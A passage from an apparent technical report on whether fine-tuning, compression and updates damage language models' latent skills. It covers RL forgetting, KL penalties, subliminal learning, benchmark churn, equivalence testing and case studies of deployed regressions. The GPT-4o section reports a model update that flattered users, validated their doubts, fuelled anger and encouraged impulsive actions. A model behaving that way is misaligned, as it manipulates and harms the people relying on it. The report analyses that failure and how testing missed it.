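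*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in all its mathematics and coding experiments. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. The last column gives results with replay, in which the researchers stored correct answers from earlier in training and kept training the model on them.

| Task | Model | 1 attempt, before | 1 attempt, after | 64 attempts, before | 64 attempts, after | 64 attempts, with replay |
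|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-3B | 15.5 | 23.1 | 63.6 | 54.0 | 62.7 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B | 12.3 | 19.7 | 60.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 23.7 | 34.4 | 77.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 |
| Coding | Qwen3-1.7B | 32.2 | 63.0 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 83.7 |
| Coding | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.4 | 66.7 | 85.8 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| Coding | Llama-3.2-3B | 23.8 | 60.5 | 80.8 | 69.8 | 77.9 |
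| Logic puzzles | Qwen2.5-3B | 6.5 | 93.4 | 76.4 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Letter arithmetic | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.4 | 31.8 | 22.4 | 31.8 | 59.4 |

Llama's loss on mathematics is about 105 of the 600 test problems. On the two kinds of puzzle, the models solved more problems within 64 attempts after training than before, so reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow what a model can do.

Shen and colleagues trace much of the loss to the way the model generates its own training data. Their algorithm compares several answers to the same problem, and the model learns nothing when all of them are wrong. Once the model stops producing a rare solution, training has no correct answer to reinforce.

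One experiment isolated the effect of order by using successful answers from reinforcement learning for supervised fine-tuning, either in their original order or shuffled. Given 64 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-3B solved 51.9% of mathematics problems after training in the original order and 59.4% after training in shuffled order. Shuffling gave better results in five of six comparisons.

They also tried two strengths of a KL penalty that kept the model close to its original version. On mathematics, the model learned less with either penalty and still solved fewer problems in 64 attempts than it did with replay. On coding, the model kept most of the rare solutions with the stronger penalty, but its first attempts improved much less.

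The form of the penalty may be part of the problem. It puts the changed model first in the KL formula, and this order mainly penalises new answers that the original would rarely give. If the original produces a solution 5% of the time, and the changed model never produces it but spreads the lost probability proportionally over the other answers, the divergence is only about 0.05. With the original model first, the divergence would grow without limit as the changed model's probability of producing the solution approached zero.

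Replay protected rare solutions better, partly because it favoured problems the model seldom solved. Replay resembles a probe set built from the model's own successes, although it keeps stored answers likely instead of freezing whole output distributions. It can protect only solutions that appeared during training. In all six mathematics and coding runs, coverage with replay was still slightly below the original model's.

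### Comparing representations

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied whether models with similar outputs also represent information in similar ways, for a class of models that includes most language models. These models turn an input x into a final vector f(x) and give each token y a vector g(y). The probability of a token is proportional to

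exp(f(x) · g(y)).

If two such models give identical probabilities for every input and token, and their vectors span the whole space, their final representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. Linear classifiers can therefore recover the same facts from both models' final representations.

Nielsen and colleagues proved that this does not extend to outputs that are close but not identical. For any nonzero KL divergence, however small, there are two models whose outputs are at least that close but whose representations are far from linearly related.

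To build such a pair, they start with a model whose token vectors have the same length and point in different directions. Each input's representation lies closest to the vector for its most likely token. They make the second model by shuffling the directions among the tokens and moving the representations to match. For every input, the same token is still the most likely in both models. As the token vectors get longer, that token's probability approaches 1 in both, so the divergence shrinks towards zero while the representations stay shuffled.

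| Length of token vectors | KL divergence | Similarity of representations (1 = linear match) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The two models differ in the tiny probabilities they give to other tokens, which hardly affect KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues therefore propose a stricter measure, the log-likelihood variance distance. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities, rescales them by how much they normally vary, and takes the largest mismatch across inputs or tokens. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions and a dissimilarity of 1 means no match. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, this bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00012.

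Two image classifiers trained separately on the same photographs had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the similarity of their representations was only 0.55. One placed trucks between cars and ships, the other between cars and horses. The divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so they are an example of similar performance more than of close agreement. On an artificial task, wider networks were closer by the stricter measure and had more similar representations, so large models may behave better than the worst case.

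A simpler measure also works. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. They prove that a small average squared difference between logits implies similar representations. A KL divergence of D limits this squared difference only to

4(ln τ)²D/τ

where τ is the lowest probability that either model gives any token. With τ at one in a million and D at 0.001, the limit is about 763,000, which is useless.

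In one set of experiments, image classifiers trained to match a teacher's logits preserved more of the concepts that a linear classifier could read from the teacher than those trained with KL divergence. A team could likewise penalise differences in logits on its probe set. However, the accompanying theorems cover only the final layer and assume that the models are close on average over the full input distribution, which a small sample may not establish.

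The theorem about KL divergence also shows only that pairs of models with badly matched representations exist. An edited model starts with the original's representations, and a small edit is unlikely to rearrange them. The theorem is more relevant after heavy retraining or distillation into a new network.

### Copying outputs on unrelated data

Evidence from subliminal learning suggests that matching outputs can preserve more than those outputs cover. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, which Cloud and colleagues introduced. A network has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and some spare outputs that mean nothing. A teacher learns to recognise digits, and then a student with the same initial weights learns only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on random noise. The student never sees a digit during training but recognises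 digits much better than chance.

The argument for a single training step is short.

1. The teacher starts from the shared weights and moves by a small step d, which lowers its training loss.
2. Its outputs on some input change by Jd, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each weight.
3. The student starts from the same weights and takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs. This step is ηJᵀJd, where η is the learning rate.
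4. The overlap between the two steps is ηdᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖², which is never negative.

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's direction, whatever inputs it trains on. Since moving along d lowers the teacher's loss, a small enough step by the student can't raise that loss, to a first approximation.

The same algebra applies to a probe set. If training has moved a model's weights by δ from the original, a small step on the penalty moves them in the direction −Gδ, where G is the penalty's curvature on the probes. The step never increases the overall distance from the original weights, which helps explain how content-free anchors can protect skills they don't represent.

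Penalizing changes in a model's probe responses does not guarantee that every skill improves, even if it brings the model closer to the original. Suppose training has added 1 to each of two weights, and a latent skill depends only on the difference between them, so the skill is unharmed. If the probe responses depend only on the first weight, a strong penalty returns that weight to its old value and leaves the second at its new value. The model is now closer to the original, but the difference between the weights has changed by 1.

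The argument is also weaker over many training steps. Li and colleagues show that J changes during training and that the teacher's other training examples interfere, so only part of the alignment remains. Transfer also depends on enough spare outputs and on inputs that affect many directions in the network, which is why random noise worked better than real data in their setting.

Li and colleagues found that transfer in their digit experiments worked only if teacher and student started from the same weights. In language models, a teacher that favours one animal can pass the preference to a student through lists of numbers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that the preference travels through accidental structure that both models share. When they added the same random noise to the weights of both models, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong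 in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that shared initial weights aren't necessary. They trained students on number lists and counted a transfer as successful when the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control model did. The table gives the results for Pythia, a family of small language models.

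| What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Sharing initial weights still helped a great deal here, but it made no consistent difference when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, which is closer to how a KL penalty works. In Pythia, number lists that reproduced only how often the teacher used each number kept between 40% and 92% of the transfer. In these cases, the student could learn much of the preference from simple patterns in the data, without any hidden match between its weights and the teacher's.

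A preference for bears is also very different from a latent skill. The teacher shows the preference whenever someone asks, and a student can acquire it by making a few words more likely. Tang and colleagues worked mostly with such preferences in small models. Korean is far more complex, and Lee and colleagues' fresh network relearned it slowly even after copying outputs on Korean text. In their experiment, training the original model to match the teacher didn't erase its Korean either, although its outputs came to match those of a model that had never learned the language.

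### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured latent knowledge before and after a change constrained by a separate probe set. Shen and colleagues come closest, but they applied their KL penalty to the training prompts and measured rare solutions to similar problems.

The insurance team could run a small version of the missing experiment. It could pick a skill that its model has but never uses at work, such as writing in Dutch, and fine-tune two copies of the model on letters, one with the probe set and one without. It could then train both copies and the original briefly on Dutch text, at several learning rates, and compare how quickly each improves. If the copy trained without the probe set improves more slowly than the other two, the probe set protected the latent knowledge. If all three improve equally fast, starting from the original weights was enough to preserve that knowledge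 without the probe set.

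## Published comparisons and deployed models

Developers who release a compressed or updated model usually publish a benchmark score close to the original's, with a phrase such as "negligible degradation". They rarely publish a relearning test or a breakdown by skill. If the team with the insurance letters reads that a compressed version of its model scores within half a point of the original, the team still doesn't know how many answers have changed.

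### Churn behind similar scores

A benchmark score changes only by the difference between the correct answers a model gains and those it loses. On a 1,000-question benchmark, a model might start failing 90 questions it used to get right and start passing 85 it used to fail. Its score would fall by half a percentage point, but its churn, the percentage of results that changed, would be 17.5%.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) measured churn from public records that show which questions each model got right. It covered 1,707 pairs, each consisting of an original model and a compressed version tested on the same task. The models had between 1.3 billion and 405 billion parameters. Median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median change in accuracy of 2.2 points.

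Newer compressed models changed much less. Median churn was 13.7% among compressed versions that hobbyists and other outside developers made of 2023 models, and 4.8% among Llama 3.1 models that Neural Magic and Red Hat compressed. In both groups, churn was about five times the change in accuracy.

In 145 pairs, the two models had identical scores, but in 128 of these they differed on individual questions. The most extreme case was a set of 198 geography questions. Both models scored 42.9%, but the compressed one had lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others. Singh cautions that an exact balance like this is more likely to occur by chance on a small test.

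These records can't show how well calibration sets work. Some of the compression methods, such as bitsandbytes, don't use one, and the records include only models that somebody chose to test and publish.

### How much of the churn is noise

A model's result on a question can change even if the model hasn't lost any skill. If a model solves a question with probability q on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds in only one of two runs is 2q(1 − q). That is 50% for a question it solves half the time and about 2% for one it solves 99% of the time. Even if a model always chooses its most likely token, a tiny change in the weights can change its answer when two answers were almost equally likely.

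The choice of questions has a large effect on churn. For *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days*, a developer writing as NinjaHawk (2026) ran Anthropic's Opus 5.5 four times on each of 2,336 questions. The model was always right or always wrong on about 97% of them, so two of those runs would have differed on about 2% of the questions at most. NinjaHawk then kept 78 questions that the model solved only some of the time. The model's average accuracy on these was 58%, so two runs of an unchanged model could differ on up to 49% of them.

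Test software can also cause churn. Singh changed the software's settings while testing one unmodified Qwen model, and the resulting churn was 0.8 to 1.6 times the churn from quantizing that model. Changing the rule for finding the final answer in the same model output raised the GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6%. The study was small and exploratory, but it shows that scores are comparable only if the settings match.

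The insurance team could estimate the noise by running its original model twice and measuring the churn between the runs. Any extra churn in the changed model would need an explanation other than noise. Losses that recur on every run and cluster in one topic would suggest a damaged skill. The team could look for them by grouping questions by topic, much as the worst-k curve separates benchmarks.

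Churn can also understate change, because it doesn't count a switch from one wrong answer to another. When Singh compared two quantized versions of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, 17.7% of results changed between right and wrong, but 28.7% of the answers were different.

### Failing to find a change and showing equivalence

Most comparisons test whether two models differ. If the result is not statistically significant, developers often treat the models as equivalent, but a small test can easily miss a large change. To show equivalence, a team has to choose a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and collect enough evidence to rule out any larger difference.

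NinjaHawk's project ran the 78 questions every day for a month to see whether Opus 5.5 was getting worse. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten. The changes from the first period were +0.7 and −1.5 points, each with a standard error of 1.8, so the project detected no change. However, the 90% confidence interval for the second change runs from −4.5 to +1.5 points, so the data are compatible with a loss of 4 points as well as a small gain.

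The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss as large as the margin and one to rule out a gain that large. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely inside the margin.

The number of questions this takes depends on churn. Each question contributes −1 to the difference if the changed model loses a correct answer, +1 if it gains one, and 0 otherwise. If gains and losses balance, the variance of these values is the churn rate p_d, and the standard error over n questions is √(p_d/n). Singh uses the planning formula

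n = ((z₁₋α + z₁₋β) × √p_d / m)²

where m is the margin. The value z₁₋α is 1.645, which limits the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%. The value z₁₋β is 0.842, which is meant to give an 80% chance of passing when the two models are equally accurate.

The two quantized versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.28% with GPTQ and 73.70% with AWQ. AWQ failed 9.12% of the questions that GPTQ solved and solved 8.54% that GPTQ failed, as shares of the whole test, so churn was 17.66%. With a margin of 2 points, the formula gives

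n = (2.487 × 0.4202 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,730.

The test had 1,000 questions. At this churn, even identical scores would leave a 90% interval of about ±2.2 points, which is too wide to show equivalence.

The formula also underestimates the number of questions needed. With 2,730 questions, each one-sided test has an 80% chance of passing, but the chance that both pass, as required, is only about 60%. Raising that chance to 80% means replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula, which increases the number of questions to about 3,780. If the models really differ slightly, even more questions are needed.

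The next table shows both versions applied to the median churn Singh found between original and compressed models, with a margin of 2 points. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Benchmark | Median churn | Questions by Singh's formula | Questions for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |

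Halving the margin quadruples these numbers. A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily need more questions, because only churn and the margin enter the formula.

Passing the test shows only that average accuracy is about the same. MMLU has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, or about 246 per subject. If a model's accuracy in one average-sized subject fell from 70% to 25%, the level of random guessing, its overall score would fall by 0.8 points. With typical churn, the model would still pass a 2-point equivalence test nearly every time. The rule of three supports a stronger claim, but it assumes that no response changed, which is rarely true of a compressed model.

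### What published claims report

Singh also audited 17 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, taken from research papers, model cards and software vendors' documentation. One turned out not to meet the audit's criteria. None of the other 16 stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number measured in the evaluation itself.

None of the 16 sources provides question-by-question results for the tasks behind its claim, although three provide them for other tasks. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the churn or check whether the losses fall in one topic. These results would be easy to publish, since a file covering a few thousand questions takes up only a few megabytes.

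The audit did not find that the claims were false. Five of the 16 sources gave too little usable information to calculate whether their tests were large enough. Ten of the other 11 used enough questions to test for equivalence within 2 points, and four of those ten used more than 42,000. All ten still have enough questions after the correction to the formula.

The exception was the paper that introduced GPTQ, which used 1,838 questions when the formula required 2,010. Singh leaves this case open because the paper doesn't report churn, and a slightly lower churn estimate would bring the requirement below 1,838. With the corrected formula, 1,838 questions are too few even if churn was at the lower quartile of similar comparisons, which would require about 1,890.

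The results from public records are less favourable. Among the older models, 4.9% of pairs passed an equivalence test with a 2-point margin and 26.5% showed a significant difference. Among the newer ones, 17.2% passed and 6.1% showed a significant difference. For 69% of the older pairs and 78% of the newer ones, the data established neither equivalence nor a difference. This is partly because the records split MMLU by subject, and these small tests make up most of the pairs. Combining the subjects would make more comparisons conclusive but could hide a loss in one subject.

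### The luck of the calibration draw

The calibration experiments in compression compared different kinds of text. Singh instead used the usual 128 sequences from C4 every time and varied only which passages were sampled. For each of five samples, Singh quantized four models to 4 bits with both GPTQ and AWQ, using the same sequences for both methods.

In the table, the range is the difference between a method's best and worst scores over the five draws. All figures are in percentage points.

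| Model | Benchmark | Average gap between methods | GPTQ range | AWQ range | Ranking reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 1.2 | 4.1 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 9.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 3.1 | 6.4 | 2.9 | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 1.8 | 1.1 | 3.4 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 4.8 | 3.5 | Yes |
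| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 1.7 | 4.0 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | Yes |

Which method scored higher depended on the draw in five of the eight cases. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, AWQ was ahead by 1.4 to 4.7 points on four draws, but GPTQ was ahead by 1.8 points on the fifth.

A single unlucky draw can greatly widen the gap between two methods. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, GPTQ was 9.1 points behind AWQ on one draw and between 0.9 and 2.3 points behind on the others. The test has over 14,000 questions, so noise from the choice of questions can't explain a gap of that size. The GSM8K results are less certain because each test had only 1,000 questions, and in three of the four cases the average gap between the methods was too small to distinguish from zero.

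Averaging over draws made the rankings more stable. In three of the five reversals, the ranking of the five-draw averages held in more than 95% of resamples of the data. A team compressing its own model could draw several calibration sets and use a separate test to choose among the resulting models, which would at least let it discard a model made with a very bad draw.

### Regressions that users noticed

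The best public evidence on deployed models comes from companies' accounts of regressions that their tests missed. These accounts describe tests on fixed sets of tasks, but none describes freezing a model's responses. They show how a sample can fail to reveal damage, but not how well freezing responses would have prevented it. They also don't show how often tests miss regressions, because companies seldom write about the ones they catch before release and can't write about the ones nobody notices.

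On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that changed the model's weights. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests before release, which included question sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, as well as safety tests, expert trials and a trial with a small number of users. The model generally did well on the question sets, and the trial users seemed to like it. But no test required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The problem became clear after two days of monitoring,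 which included user feedback, and the company began a full rollback on 28 April.

The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. A team that tests changes separately therefore also needs to test them together.

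Comparing the old and new models' responses to a probe set of emotional conversations could have revealed the shift even if nobody had thought to score sycophancy. However, OpenAI intended to change the model's personality, so many responses would have differed anyway, and someone would still have had to recognise which differences were harmful.

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* attributes the decline in August and early September 2025 to three separate problems in the systems that ran Anthropic's Claude models. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the faults affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. Users complained first,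 but their reports initially looked like normal variation.

Testing the model on healthy servers could not have revealed these faults, however many questions the test contained. A random sample of twenty live requests from the worst hour would have had a 97% chance of including an affected one, but a tester would still have had to notice the poorer response. Anthropic later extended its evaluations to its production systems (*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, 2025).

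Users of the coding assistant Claude Code encountered another set of regressions in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software and instructions around the models.

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. Internal tests had shown slightly lower performance, which the company accepted as a fair price. Users disagreed, and it restored the higher setting on 7 April.
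- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. The change had passed code reviews, automated tests and trials by staff. After users reported that the model was forgetful and repetitive, engineers took over a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the models to keep their text between actions to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. When engineers later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop, and they removed the instruction on 20 April.

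The bug resembles the loss of a long-tail skill because it appeared only under a condition that the tests rarely or never included. The word limits better support using larger test sets, since a broader selection of ordinary tests was enough to expose the drop.

User complaints don't reliably show when a deployed model has gotten worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes users trading anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts for weeks to work out what had changed. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

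One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the actions a model takes through other software (InfoQ, 2026). She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she reported closely match the faults Anthropic found.
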